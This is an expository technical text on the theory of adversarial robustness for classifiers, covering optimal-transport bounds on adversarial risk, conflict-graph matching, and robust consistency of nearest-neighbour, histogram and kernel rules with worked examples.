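In the definition of adversarial risk, the attacker knows the classifier and alters each input in response. If the order is reversed, the attacker must first commit to one way of altering the data, and the learner then picks the best classifier for the altered data.

Let $p_+(S)$ be the probability that an example has label +1 and an input in the set $S$, and define $p_-(S)$ likewise for −1. The attack turns $p_+$ into $q_+$ and $p_-$ into $q_-$, moving no part of the probability further than $r$. In optimal transport terms, the infinity-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty$ is at most $r$ between $p_+$ and $q_+$, and between $p_-$ and $q_-$. The learner then faces a classification problem without an attacker, and can do no better than the Bayes classifier for $q_+$ and $q_-$.

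Any such attack gives a lower bound on adversarial risk. A classifier's risk against an attacker who responds to it is at least its error rate on the altered data, which is at least the Bayes error rate on those data. Pydi and Jog prove that the best attack makes the bound exact:

$$1-A_r^*(\mathcal{D})\;=\;\max_{\substack{W_\infty(p_+,q_+)\le r\\ W_\infty(p_-,q_-)\le r}}\;\min_f\;\big[q_+(f=-1)+q_-(f=+1)\big].$$

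The lowest adversarial risk equals the highest ordinary Bayes error that an attacker can create. An attacker with the best strategy does just as well by committing to it before the classifier is chosen. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) credits Pydi and Jog with the first theorem of this kind.

They also prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of a classifier and an attack from which neither side gains by deviating alone. Their proof covers Euclidean space and more general metric spaces with a midpoint property. Without midpoints, two inputs at most $2r$ apart may have no point within $r$ of both. For example, if inputs must be whole numbers and $r=0.5$, then 0 and 1 are $2r$ apart, but the attacker cannot move either of them.

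The best attack can also be used to find the best classifiers. Let $\hat\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input found at $x$ after this attack has the label +1. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that we can threshold $\hat\eta$ at 1/2, as the Bayes classifier does with $\eta$. Answering +1 only where $\hat\eta>1/2$ gives an $r$-optimal classifier with, in effect, the smallest possible +1 region, and also answering +1 where $\hat\eta=1/2$ gives one with the largest. According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), the $r$-optimal classifier is unique, up to changes that do not affect the risk, exactly when $\hat\eta=1/2$ has probability zero under some optimal attack.

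### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose two classes are equally likely, with positive inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and negative inputs from one with mean −1, both with standard deviation 1. For $r\le 1$, the attacker can shift every positive input left by $r$ and every negative input right by $r$, so that the means become $1-r$ and $-1+r$. The best classifier for the shifted data still has its boundary at 0, and its error rate on that data is $P(Z\le r-1)$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. No classifier has a lower adversarial risk than this, and the classifier with its boundary at 0 achieves it.

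The classifier with its boundary at 0 attains that value on the original data. The attacker can make it misclassify a positive example exactly when the input is below $r$, which again has probability $P(Z\le r-1)$, and the negative class is symmetrical. This classifier's robust risk equals the lower bound from the attack, so the attack and the classifier are both optimal.

| Radius | Class means after the attack | Lowest adversarial risk | Highest astuteness |
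|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and 1 | 0.159 | 0.841 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.691 |
| 1 | both 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At $r=1$ the attack makes the classes identical, so $\hat\eta$ is 1/2 everywhere. The smallest optimal +1 region is then empty and the largest is the whole line, so both constant classifiers are optimal, as is the boundary at 0. For larger radii the attacker can still make the classes identical, so the lowest risk stays at 0.5, but the boundary at 0 is no longer optimal. At $r=1.5$ its astuteness is 0.31.

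The attacker needs to shift even the inputs far from the boundary, because an attack aimed at one classifier can give a very weak bound on what the others can achieve. Suppose an attacker with $r=0.5$ moves only the inputs that can cross the boundary at 0. Inputs from the positive class between 0 and 0.5 move left by 0.5, and inputs from the negative class between −0.5 and 0 move right by 0.5. A classifier with its boundary at 0 then errs on 30.9% of examples, the same as under the full shift. But every input now between −0.5 and 0 is from the positive class, and every input between 0 and 0.5 is from the negative class. A learner trained on these data would reverse its labels between −0.5 and 0.5 and err on only 6.7% of examples.

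### Conflicts in a finite dataset

For equally likely classes, Pydi and Jog give an equivalent formula, due to earlier work, which leads to a method for finite data:

$$1-A_r^*(\mathcal{D})=\tfrac12\big(1-D_r\big).$$

$D_r$ is the smallest possible fraction of pairs more than $2r$ apart when we pair off the whole positive class with the whole negative class. If a pair is at most $2r$ apart, the attacker can move both members to the same point, where any classifier gets one of them wrong. Pydi and Jog extend the result to classes of unequal size.

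The conflict graph of a dataset has a node for each example and an edge between any two examples with opposite labels that are at most $2r$ apart. By the last section's argument about regions more than $2r$ apart, some classifier is correct and robust on every example in a set exactly when no edge joins two of them. The highest astuteness on $n$ examples is therefore the size of the largest set with no edges between its examples, divided by $n$.

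We can find that set by removing a minimum vertex cover, the smallest group of nodes whose removal leaves no edges. Finding one is hard for graphs in general. With two classes, however, every edge joins a positive example to a negative one, so the graph is bipartite. By Kőnig's theorem, its minimum vertex cover has as many nodes as its maximum matching has edges, where a matching is a set of edges that share no nodes. Standard algorithms find a maximum matching efficiently. If it has $m$ edges, the highest possible astuteness is $1-m/n$.

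As an example, take negative examples at 0.0 and 1.0 and positive examples at 0.8, 1.5 and 3.0.

| Radius | Conflicts (at most $2r$ apart) | A maximum matching | Examples to give up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8–1.0, 1.0–1.5 | 0.8–1.0 | 1.0 | 4/5 |
| 0.45 | 0.0–0.8, 0.8–1.0, 1.0–1.5 | 0.0–0.8, 1.0–1.5 | 0.8 and 1.0 | 3/5 |

At $r=0.45$, the matching pairs 0.0 with 0.8 and 1.0 with 1.5. An attacker can move both examples in the first pair to 0.4 and both in the second to 1.25. The examples in each pair have opposite labels, so every classifier loses at least two examples. A classifier that predicts −1 below 0.75 and +1 above it loses exactly two. The constant classifier +1 also loses two, at 0.0 and 1.0, as does a classifier with its boundary at 2, which loses 0.8 and 1.5.

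The matching must be as large as possible. An attacker who first matches the closest pair, 0.8 and 1.0, guarantees only one error instead of two, because every other conflicting pair includes one of those points.

When examples have unequal weights, the matching becomes a flow of probability between conflicting inputs. In the three-point distribution at $r=3$, the negative input 0 has probability 0.4 and conflicts with both positive inputs. The attacker can pair all of that 0.4 with positive probability, so robust accuracy is at most 0.6, as in the earlier table. Adversarial pruning keeps the largest set of examples without conflicts as training data.

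### Three or more classes

García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, work with classifiers that output a probability for each label. The loss is one minus the probability of the correct label. For finite data, earlier work had reduced finding the lowest robust loss to a linear program. Each example $x_i$ gets a number $\psi_i$, the lowest probability that the classifier gives the correct label anywhere in the ball of radius $r$ around $x_i$. The program maximises the average of the $\psi_i$ under linear constraints. Whenever differently labelled examples have balls that all share a point, their $\psi_i$ must add up to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities at that point add up to 1.

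With two classes, the only such groups are the edges of the conflict graph. The program then has an optimal solution that uses only zeros and ones, and it gives the same ceiling as the matching.

With three classes this can fail. Suppose three examples with different labels sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1. Every two balls overlap from $r=0.5$, but all three share a point only from $r\approx 0.577$, the distance from a corner to the centre. At $r=0.55$ the program assigns 1/2 to each example, so the ceiling is 1/2. A classifier that must give one definite label at each point can protect only one of the three, so its ceiling is 1/3. Matching can't be used to find this lower ceiling, because the largest matching in a triangle has one edge, while removing all the edges requires discarding two nodes. At $r=0.6$ all three balls contain the centre, and the ceiling is 1/3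 for both kinds of classifier.

The number of constraints also grows quickly. With ten classes of 100 examples each, there are $100^{10}$ ways to choose one example from every class, and the program may need a constraint for each. García Trillos and García Trillos keep only constraints on groups of two or three labels. Dropping constraints can only raise the program's maximum, so the result is still a valid upper bound on every classifier's robust accuracy, though perhaps a loose one. In the triangle at $r=0.6$, keeping only the pairs would give 1/2 instead of 1/3. They found that limiting the group size made little difference at small radii on 200 images of handwritten digits from four classes.

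Their main result extends the method to other losses, including cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label and is the usual training loss for neural networks. The constraints stay the same, and the program minimises the average of $-\log\psi_i$. In the five-point example at $r=0.3$, the best values of $\psi_i$ are 1/3 for the example at 1.0, 2/3 for those at 0.8 and 1.5, and 1 for the other two, so no model can have an average worst-case cross-entropy below 0.38 on these data. The bound of 0.2 from counting errors also holds for cross-entropy, because $-\log v$ is never less than $1-v$, but it is weaker.

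The theorem assumes that the loss is convex in the predicted probabilities and that some prediction has a finite loss whatever the true label. For an attacker with a fixed radius, it also needs a locally compact space, such as ordinary Euclidean space. The minimum is over all measurable classifiers, so the bound applies to every network architecture, but a particular architecture may be unable to come near it. The bound can also be hard to compute. In the digit test, with distance measured by the largest change in any pixel, the solver for cross-entropy did not converge at large radii within the allotted steps.

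### An error bar for the ceiling

At every radius, a sample's ceiling is on average at least as high as the ceiling of the distribution that generated it, because an $r$-optimal classifier for the distribution has an average astuteness of $A_r^*$ on random samples, and the best classifier for each sample does at least as well. For example, if we draw a sample from the two Gaussian classes, no two inputs coincide, so at $r=0$ the conflict graph has no edges and the sample's ceiling is 100%, while the distribution's is 84%.

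Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove two central limit theorems about the random variation, but for a different attacker. This attacker may move an input any distance $d$, and they subtract a penalty such as $(d/r)^p$, with $p>1$, from the errors the attack causes. Causing an error gains the attacker at most 1, so a move longer than $r$ is never worthwhile. As $p$ grows, the penalty shrinks to zero for any shorter move and grows without limit for any longer one, which approximates the fixed radius.

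Let $R_n$ be the lowest risk on a sample of $n$ examples under this attacker. The first theorem states that

$$\sqrt{n}\,\big(R_n-\mathbb{E}R_n\big)\;\to\;\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad \sigma^2=\operatorname{Var}\big(g_y(x)\big),$$

where $g_y(x)$ plays the same part as $\psi$ in the linear program and is the contribution of the example $(x,y)$ to the best attainable score. The sample risk thus varies as if it were an average of $n$ independent terms. If $g$ were 1 for 80% of examples and 0 for the rest, $\sigma$ would be 0.4, and with 1,000 examples a 95% interval would extend 2.5 percentage points either way.

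The interval is for the expected sample risk $\mathbb{E}R_n$, so it does not account for the bias. Kim and Kwon's second theorem replaces $\mathbb{E}R_n$ with the risk of a distribution, after adding random noise to the inputs of both the sample and the distribution. The centre no longer depends on the sample size, but it describes the noisy distribution instead of the original one.

Both theorems require the cost of an attack to be strictly convex in the displacement and to grow faster than the distance. They also require $g$ to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes that have densities on connected regions, as long as the optimal attack leaves part of at least one class unpaired. If it pairs everything, $g$ stays optimal when we add a constant to it for one class and subtract the same constant for the other. This changes $\sigma$, so the theorem no longer determines the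 width of the interval. For three or more classes, uniqueness remains an assumption. The second theorem also requires smooth noise and a condition on the tails of the data, which bounded data satisfy.

These conditions exclude the attacker with a fixed radius, for whom a tiny change in the data can abruptly change the lowest risk. Kim and Kwon place three equally likely inputs with different labels at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and measure distance as the sum of the changes in the two coordinates. At $r=1$ the attacker can move all three to the origin, so the lowest risk is 2/3. If the third input moves outwards even slightly, it no longer conflicts with the others and the lowest risk drops to 1/3.

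A cruder bound does cover the fixed radius. If we replace one of the $n$ examples, the largest set without conflicts grows or shrinks by at most one, so the sample's ceiling $\hat A_r$ changes by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, a general result about functions of independent data that no single observation affects much, then limits the probability that $\hat A_r$ falls more than $t$ below its average to $e^{-2nt^2}$. Since that average is at least $A_r^*$, with 95% confidence

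$$A_r^*\;\le\;\hat A_r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 examples the added term is 3.9 percentage points. The bound assumes only that the examples are independent draws from the distribution, but it does not limit how far $\hat A_r$ can be above $A_r^*$. To bound $A_r^*$ from below, we can measure any trained classifier's astuteness on fresh examples, with a guarantee for each ball, since $A_r^*$ is at least as high as any classifier's astuteness.

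## Testing a learning rule when the classes are well separated

The easiest test for a learning rule is a distribution on which the highest astuteness is 1. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a distribution $r$-separated if there are sets $T^+$ and $T^-$ such that every positive example has its input in $T^+$, every negative example has its input in $T^-$, and every point of $T^+$ is more than $2r$ from every point of $T^-$. The labels then contain no noise, no sample contains a conflict, and some classifier is correct and robust on every example.

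A rule therefore only has to put its boundary between the classes, at least $r$ from both. As in the earlier two-interval example, its accuracy does not show whether it has done so.

### A histogram that stays at 0.8

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that a consistent rule can fail this test. In their example, half the data points are positive, with inputs spread evenly over $[0,\tfrac14)$, and half are negative, with inputs spread evenly over $(\tfrac12,1]$. The radius is $r=0.1$, so the gap of 0.25 between the classes is wider than $2r$. Suppose altered inputs must also stay between 0 and 1, and the histogram classifier starts from this whole interval.

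Given enough data, the histogram splits the interval at 0.5 and then splits the left half at 0.25. All the training points in the left half lie below 0.25, and the histogram keeps dividing the cells there. The cell $[0.25,0.5)$ is empty, so it never splits again and keeps the default label −1.

The boundary is therefore at 0.25, the edge of the positive class, and an attacker can push any positive input above 0.15 across it. Those inputs make up 40% of the positive class and 20% of the data, so the astuteness is 0.8. More data only makes the cells inside the two classes smaller, so the astuteness stays at 0.8 even as the accuracy tends to 1.

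The boundary would have to lie between 0.35 and 0.4 to protect every example. A default of +1 would move it to 0.5 and instead expose the negative inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, giving an astuteness of 0.9. If the attacker could also move inputs outside the interval, the original default of −1 would expose the positive inputs below 0.1 as well, because the histogram outputs −1 outside its starting cube. The astuteness would then be 0.6.

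### Two theorems about weights

The table compares Stone's conditions for ordinary consistency with Theorem 12 of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, which gives a condition for $r$-consistency on an $r$-separated distribution. In the table, $X$ is a fresh input, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the training inputs, and the expectations are over both.

| | Stone's theorem | Theorem 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions | all | $r$-separated |
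| Far-away weight | $\mathbb{E}\sum_i w_i(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{d(x_i,X)>a\}\to 0$ for every $a>0$ | $\mathbb{E}\sup_{x':\,d(x',X)\le a}\sum_i w_i(x')\,\mathbf{1}\{d(x_i,x')>b\}\to 0$ whenever $0<a<b$ |
| Largest weight | $\mathbb{E}\max_i w_i(X)\to 0$ | no condition |
| Domination | $\mathbb{E}\sum_i w_i(X)\,\varphi(x_i)\le c\,\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(X)$ for some constant $c$ and every non-negative $\varphi$ with a finite mean | no condition |
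| Conclusion | accuracy approaches that of the Bayes classifier | astuteness at any radius below $r$ approaches 1 |

Stone's condition on far-away weight requires that, as the sample grows, training points farther than $a$ from a random input $X$ lose their influence on the vote at $X$. Since $X$ never falls in the gap between the classes, the condition does not limit the weights used to classify inputs in the gap.

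Theorem 12 rules this out by taking a supremum. The weight on far-away training points must vanish simultaneously at every point in the ball of radius $a$ around $X$, including points where no example will ever occur. A point in the gap between the classes may have no training point within $a$, so the theorem allows weight on training points up to $b$ away, for any $b$ larger than $a$. Since the ball includes $X$ itself, the new condition implies Stone's.

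The other two conditions in Stone's theorem address problems that do not arise with separated data. In *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces*, Györfi, Pestov and colleagues (2026) describe the three conditions as controlling approximation, locality and label noise.

- The largest-weight condition deals with noise. If no training point has much weight, the vote averages over many labels and chance errors cancel. When every label is correct, there are no such errors, and a single neighbour is as reliable as a thousand.
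- The domination condition deals with approximation. The label probability $\eta$ may jump about erratically, so Stone's proof replaces it with a continuous function that is close to it on average. Domination ensures that the rule doesn't concentrate its weight on the training points where the replacement is poor. On separated data $\eta$ is 1 on $T^+$ and 0 on $T^-$, with a gap between them, so it is already continuous and needs no replacement.

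Stone proved that his conditions are necessary and sufficient for the more general problem of estimating the average of a numerical response, when the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Theorem 12 can relax these conditions only because it covers fewer distributions.

If the classes are not separated, a learning rule can be inconsistent even when the labels have no noise. Györfi and colleagues point to distributions on an infinite-dimensional space where the input determines the label exactly, but the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule is inconsistent for every choice of $k$ that grows without limit while $k/n$ shrinks to zero. The neighbours get arbitrarily close to $X$, but their labels need not match the label at $X$, because inputs with the other label can be just as close.

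When the classes are separated, Theorem 12 has a short proof. Let $X$ be a positive input, $\gamma$ a slack, and $x'$ any altered input within $r-\gamma$ of $X$. Every negative training input is more than $2r$ from $X$, so it is more than $r+\gamma$ from $x'$. If the training points farther than $r$ from $x'$ have less than half the weight at $x'$, the positive points have more than half, and the rule outputs +1 at $x'$. The same argument applies to negative inputs.

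Let $Z$ be the greatest far-away weight at any point of the ball, with $a=r-\gamma$ and $b=r$. An attacker can succeed at $X$ only if $Z\ge 1/2$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most twice the mean of $Z$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-A_{r-\gamma}(f_n,\mathcal{D})\big]\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}[Z].$$

Under the theorem's condition, the right-hand side tends to zero. Setting $x'=X$ in the same argument shows that Stone's condition on far-away weight is enough by itself for accuracy on separated data, as Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also remark.

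According to the paper, histograms do not satisfy the conditions of Theorem 12. The weights must sum to one at every point, but in an empty cell they are all zero. Histograms do meet the condition on the limit in the table. Their non-empty cells shrink as the sample grows, so a training point never influences the vote at a distant point, and the limit is zero.

This suggests repairing the histogram by using the label of the nearest training point in every empty cell. The weights then sum to one everywhere, and the far-away weight still vanishes if the starting cube stays fixed. By Theorem 12, the repaired rule is $r$-consistent on separated data. In the example, its boundary tends to 0.375, the middle of the gap.

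### Why one neighbour is enough

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule needs no such repair, because every point has a nearest training point. Suppose again that $X$ is positive and that $x'$ lies within $r-\gamma$ of it. If there is a training point within $2\gamma$ of $X$, its label must be positive when $2\gamma\le 2r$, and its distance from $x'$ is at most

$$(r-\gamma)+2\gamma=r+\gamma.$$

Every negative training point is farther from $x'$ than this, so the nearest neighbour of $x'$ is positive. The rule is therefore robust at $X$ with radius $r-\gamma$ whenever the sample contains a point within $2\gamma$ of $X$.

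It remains to show that a large sample contains such a point for almost every $X$. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri choose a finite number $s$ of balls of radius $\gamma$ that together contain all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability. Each ball has probability at least some $\alpha>0$. A sample of $n$ examples misses a given ball with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^n$, so it misses at least one of the $s$ balls with probability at most $s(1-\alpha)^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. If the sample has a point in every ball, any $X$ in one of the balls has a training point within $2\gamma$, the diameter of the ball. The required $n$ depends on $\alpha$, which can be very small when inputs have many dimensions.

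The argument also works for $k$ neighbours if each ball contains at least $k$ training points. For large $n$, with high probability, every ball contains at least $n\alpha/2$. This leads to their Corollary 14:

- if $k_n/n\to 0$, the $k_n$-nearest-neighbour rule is $r$-consistent on every $r$-separated distribution.

When the classes are well separated, a $k_n$-nearest neighbor classifier is robustly consistent as long as $k_n/n$ shrinks to zero. $k_n$ does not have to grow, as it must for ordinary consistency on all distributions, so $k_n=1$ is allowed. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later call the shrinking of $k_n/n$ "locality" and the growth of $k_n$ "precision".

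The ratio $k_n/n$ must still shrink as $n$ grows. If one class makes up 10% of the data and $k$ is always a quarter of the sample, the other class outvotes it everywhere, and both accuracy and astuteness stay at 0.9. With the $k$ of about 22,700 from Wang and colleagues' bound, any class with fewer than 11,350 examples would also lose every vote. Their bound allows for noisy labels, and the large $k$ has no benefit without noise.

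In the interval example, the 1-nearest-neighbour boundary is at about 0.377 on average with 50 training points of each label. Every example is safe when the boundary is between 0.35 and 0.4. The histogram's boundary is outside this range, at 0.25 for any large sample.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri state their results for totally bounded spaces, which finitely many balls of any chosen radius can cover. The proof of Corollary 14 only needs such balls to cover most of the probability. This is possible in any separable space, meaning one with a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. The infinite-dimensional space in which Györfi and colleagues note that the nearest neighbour rule fails is separable, so the rule can be inconsistent on some noise-free distributions there and still be $r$-consistent on all the $r$-separated ones.

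### How quickly a kernel must fall

A kernel classifier gives some weight to every training point if its kernel is never zero. Whether it is astute depends on how the total weight of many distant points compares with that of a few near ones. Corollary 15 of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri states that a kernel classifier is $r$-consistent on every $r$-separated distribution if

$$h_n\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lim_{u\to\infty}\frac{K(cu)}{K(u)}=0\ \text{ for every } c>1.$$

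The second requirement is that $K(cu)/K(u)$ tends to zero as $u$ grows, for every fixed $c>1$. This means that a training point $c$ times as far away as another has almost no weight relative to it when both are distant. The Gaussian kernel $K(u)=e^{-u^2}$ meets the requirement because the ratio is $e^{-(c^2-1)u^2}$. An inverse power $K(u)=u^{-p}$ fails because the ratio is $c^{-p}$ at every distance. Kernels that decay faster than any inverse polynomial, including most popular ones, meet the requirement.

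The proof weighs the two groups of points against each other. Let $x'$ be within $r-\gamma$ of a positive input $X$. Using balls of radius $\gamma/4$ in the covering argument, we can arrange that at least $n\alpha/2$ positive training points lie within $r-\gamma/2$ of $x'$. At most $n$ negative ones lie beyond $r+\gamma$. For a decreasing kernel, the total weight of the negative points divided by that of the nearby positive points is at most

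$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{K\big((r+\gamma)/h_n\big)}{K\big((r-\gamma/2)/h_n\big)}.$$

The factor $2/\alpha$ may be very large, but it doesn't depend on $n$. As $h_n$ shrinks, the ratio of kernel values tends to zero and eventually offsets any imbalance in the number of points.

The imbalance remains with a slowly decaying kernel. In the following example, which is not from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's paper, 10% of the data sit at −1 with label −1, and 90% sit at +1 with label +1. The kernel is $K(u)=1/(1+u^2)$, and the bandwidth $h$ shrinks to zero.

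At the input −1, the negative points have total weight proportional to $0.1\times K(0)=0.1$. The positive points, at distance 2, have $0.9\,h^2/(h^2+4)$, which tends to zero. The rule therefore labels both inputs correctly once $h$ is small enough, and its accuracy tends to 1. Between the inputs, where $h$ is small compared with both distances, $K$ behaves like $h^2$ divided by the squared distance. The boundary is where the two totals are equal:

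$$\frac{0.1}{(1+x)^2}=\frac{0.9}{(1-x)^2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1-x=3(1+x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=-0.5.$$

The bandwidth cancels out, so shrinking it does not move the boundary to the middle. Inputs at −1 are robust only up to radius 0.5. The classes are 2 apart, so a boundary at 0 would make both robust up to radius 1. At any $r$ between 0.5 and 1, the astuteness tends to 0.9, while the optimum is 1.

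Faster decay moves the boundary towards the middle:

| Kernel $K(u)$ | Boundary at $h=0.1$ | Boundary as $h\to 0$ | Robust radius of the lighter class in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(1+u^2)$ | −0.507 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| $1/(1+u^4)$ | −0.268 | −0.268 | 0.73 |
| $e^{-u^2}$ | −0.005 | 0 | 1 |

A slow kernel performs worse as the classes become more imbalanced. If the lighter class had 1% of the data instead of 10%, its robust radius under $1/(1+u^2)$ would be only 0.18.

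On the line, the slow kernel $1/(1+u^2)$ decreases with distance and has a finite integral, and a kernel of this kind gives a consistent rule on every distribution if $h_n\to 0$ and $nh_n\to\infty$. So here too ordinary consistency does not guarantee astuteness, and this time the failure does not involve empty cells or default labels.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use a different example to argue that a kernel needs some condition, but the example doesn't establish this. Their kernel, $e^{-\min(u,\,0.2)^2}$, stops falling at $u=0.2$, and they again place 10% of the mass at −1 and 90% at +1. However small the bandwidth, a training point at +1 still gets 96% as much weight as one at −1 when the rule classifies the input −1. The rule therefore gives −1 the majority label, which is wrong even without an attack, so the rule is not consistent, contrary to what they state.

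They leave open which condition on the kernel is necessary. Two-point distributions give an answer if we want $r$-consistency for every bandwidth sequence that shrinks to zero. Suppose that for some $c>1$ the ratio $K(cu)/K(u)$ does not tend to zero as $u$ grows. Then it stays above some $\lambda>0$ along a sequence of $u$ that tends to infinity. Put two inputs with opposite labels slightly more than $2r$ apart, and make one more than $1/\lambda$ times as probable as the other. Consider the point between them that is $c$ times as far from the heavier input as from the lighter one. Because $c>1$, this point is less than $r$ from the lighter input. Choose the bandwidths so that its distance from the lighter input, divided by the bandwidth, runs through that sequence of $u$. In large samples the heavier class then wins the vote at this point, so the classifier is not robust at the lighter input.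 The decay condition in Corollary 15 is therefore necessary for $r$-consistency under every such bandwidth sequence.

A kernel can also fall too abruptly. *Stone's theorem for distributional regression in Wasserstein distance* (2023) shows that, for inputs with $d$ coordinates, boxed kernels, which are zero beyond some multiple of the bandwidth $h_n$, satisfy Stone's three requirements if and only if $h_n\to0$ and $nh_n^d\to\infty$.

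The simplest boxed kernel gives equal weight to all training points within $h_n$ and none to the rest. When $h_n$ is small, most points in the gap have no training point within $h_n$, so the classifier assigns them a default label, as the histogram does. With default −1, the boundary in the interval example tends to 0.25 and the astuteness to 0.8. Corollary 15 excludes such kernels because it assumes that $K$ is positive everywhere. A Gaussian kernel gives tiny weights in the gap, but dividing them by their sum makes them add up to one, and the nearest training points then decide the label.

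### Half-moons

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested the contrast between nearest neighbours and histograms on the half-moons data set, two interlocking arcs in the plane with one label each. Without noise, the data are 0.1-separated when distance is measured as the larger of the differences in the two coordinates. They trained a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier and a histogram on samples of increasing size and measured astuteness at $r=0.1$ on test examples.

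The experiments used exact tests instead of attacks that might miss an adversarial example. For the nearest-neighbour rule, the test came from *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. For the histogram, each cell is a square, and so is the set of points an attacker can reach under the $\ell_\infty$ distance. The two squares overlap exactly when the distance from the input to the cell's centre is at most $r$ plus half the cell's side length. An attack therefore exists if and only if some cell with the wrong label meets this condition.

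As the sample grew, the nearest-neighbour classifier's astuteness converged to 1 and the histogram's to 0.5. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri attribute the histogram's result to its shrinking cells. With little data, the cells are large, and those next to the positive arc often contain positive training points. As the sample grows, the cells shrink, more of the space around the arc falls in empty cells labelled −1, and the histogram becomes more vulnerable.

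The limit of 0.5, lower than the 0.8 of the interval example, fits this explanation. On an interval, a positive input far from the ends has only positive inputs around it, so the attacker cannot reach an empty cell. An arc has no width, so every positive input on it has empty space within reach on both sides. If all the positive examples are vulnerable and the default keeps all the negative ones safe, the astuteness is one half.

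## Repairing the training data when the classes overlap

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule is robust when the classes are well separated, but not when the labels are noisy. To repair the data, one deletes training points until those with opposite labels are far apart, then trains an ordinary rule on the rest. Wang and colleagues choose different points to delete than *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* does, so the resulting rules approach different classifiers.

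### Protecting the points with reliable labels

The modified 1-nearest-neighbour rule of Wang and colleagues takes a separation $r$, a margin $\Delta$ and a failure probability $\delta$ as parameters. It works in four steps, with labels coded as 0 and 1.

1. For each training input, average the labels of its $k=3\ln(2n/\delta)/\Delta^2$ nearest neighbours. If the average is more than $\Delta$ away from 1/2, the majority label is the confident label there. Otherwise the input has none.
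2. Mark a training point red if its own label equals its confident label and every training input within $r$ has the same confident label.
3. Keep the largest set of training points that includes all the red ones and in which opposite labels are more than $r$ apart.
4. Classify new inputs by their nearest neighbour in this set.

With $k$ this large, all $n$ averages are within $\Delta$ of their expected values with probability at least $1-\delta$. Step 3 is always possible because red points never conflict. If a positive and a negative red point were within $r$ of each other, they would have to share the same confident label, but one is confidently positive and the other confidently negative.

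Wang and colleagues set $\Delta=0.45$ and $\delta=0.1$ in their experiments. For 2,000 training points this gives $k=157$ neighbours, and a label counts as confident only if more than 95% of those neighbours share it. The final classifier still uses one neighbour.

The theorem concerns inputs $x$ where the label probability stays more than $\Delta$ away from 1/2 at every point within $r+\tau$ of $x$ and slightly beyond, for some small $\tau$. If there is also enough probability within $\tau$ of $x$, a large sample very probably contains a training point there with the likelier label, and the algorithm marks it red. Every kept point with the other label is then more than $r$ from that red point. By the theorem, the classifier is robust at $x$ with radius $r-2\tau$. As the sample grows, $\Delta$ and $\tau$ can shrink, so the classifier should become robust almost everywhere that the Bayes classifier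 is.

However, the argument supports only about half that radius. If the attacker moves $x$ by $\rho$, the red point is up to $\rho+\tau$ away, and an opposing point could be as close as $r-\rho-\tau$. The red point is guaranteed to be closer only if $\rho\le r/2-\tau$. The published proof covers only altered inputs within $\tau$ of $x$.

The stated radius can be too large. Suppose 30% of the inputs are spread evenly over $[-1,0]$, where +1 has probability 0.9, and 70% over $[0,1]$, where +1 has probability 0.1. With $r=0.2$, the red positive points reach up to −0.2. Between −0.2 and 0.2 the rule keeps as many points as it can. Since the negative side is denser, it keeps the negatives from 0 upwards and drops the positives above −0.2, which puts the boundary at −0.1. With $\tau=0.02$, the theorem gives a radius of 0.16 at the input −0.23, but the boundary is only 0.13 away.

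### Why reliable labels can be the wrong ones to protect

Even with the radius corrected, the rule is designed to protect the regions where the Bayes classifier is robust, which can lose more astuteness than it gains. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$, and the label +1 has probability 0.9 on a strip from 0.375 to 0.625 and probability 0.1 elsewhere. At $r=0.1$ the Bayes classifier is robust on the middle 0.05 of the strip and on the outer 0.275 at either end of the interval, so its astuteness is $0.9\times0.6=0.54$. A classifier that always predicts −1 has an astuteness of 0.70, which is the highest possible.

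The rule of Wang and colleagues, run with $r=0.1$, marks the positive points in the middle of the strip as red, so it must remove all the negative points within 0.1 of them. Without the red points, it could drop the strip. In large samples its boundaries end up within 0.05 of the strip's edges, and its astuteness at radius 0.1 is between 0.54 and 0.59.

When the separation is doubled to 0.2, the strip is too narrow for any positive point to be red. The rule then keeps all the negative points and reaches 0.70. When there are no red points, the rule keeps the largest separated subset.

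Wang and colleagues tested their rule on two noisy half-moons, on images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and on data for predicting whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, is older than 10.5 years. They compared it with the ordinary 1-nearest-neighbour rule and with versions that add adversarial examples to the training data. Their rule was more accurate under attack at every radius on the half-moons and the abalones when the attacker knew the classifier. On the digits it was slightly worse at small radii and better at large ones. They attribute the difference to the small sample of 2,000 images in 784 dimensions. They used standard attacks, and stronger ones might lower all these accuracies.

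### Keeping as many points as possible

Adversarial pruning can remove any training point, even one with a reliable label. It keeps the largest subset of the training data in which points with different labels are more than $2r$ apart. For two classes, matching on the conflict graph finds this subset efficiently.

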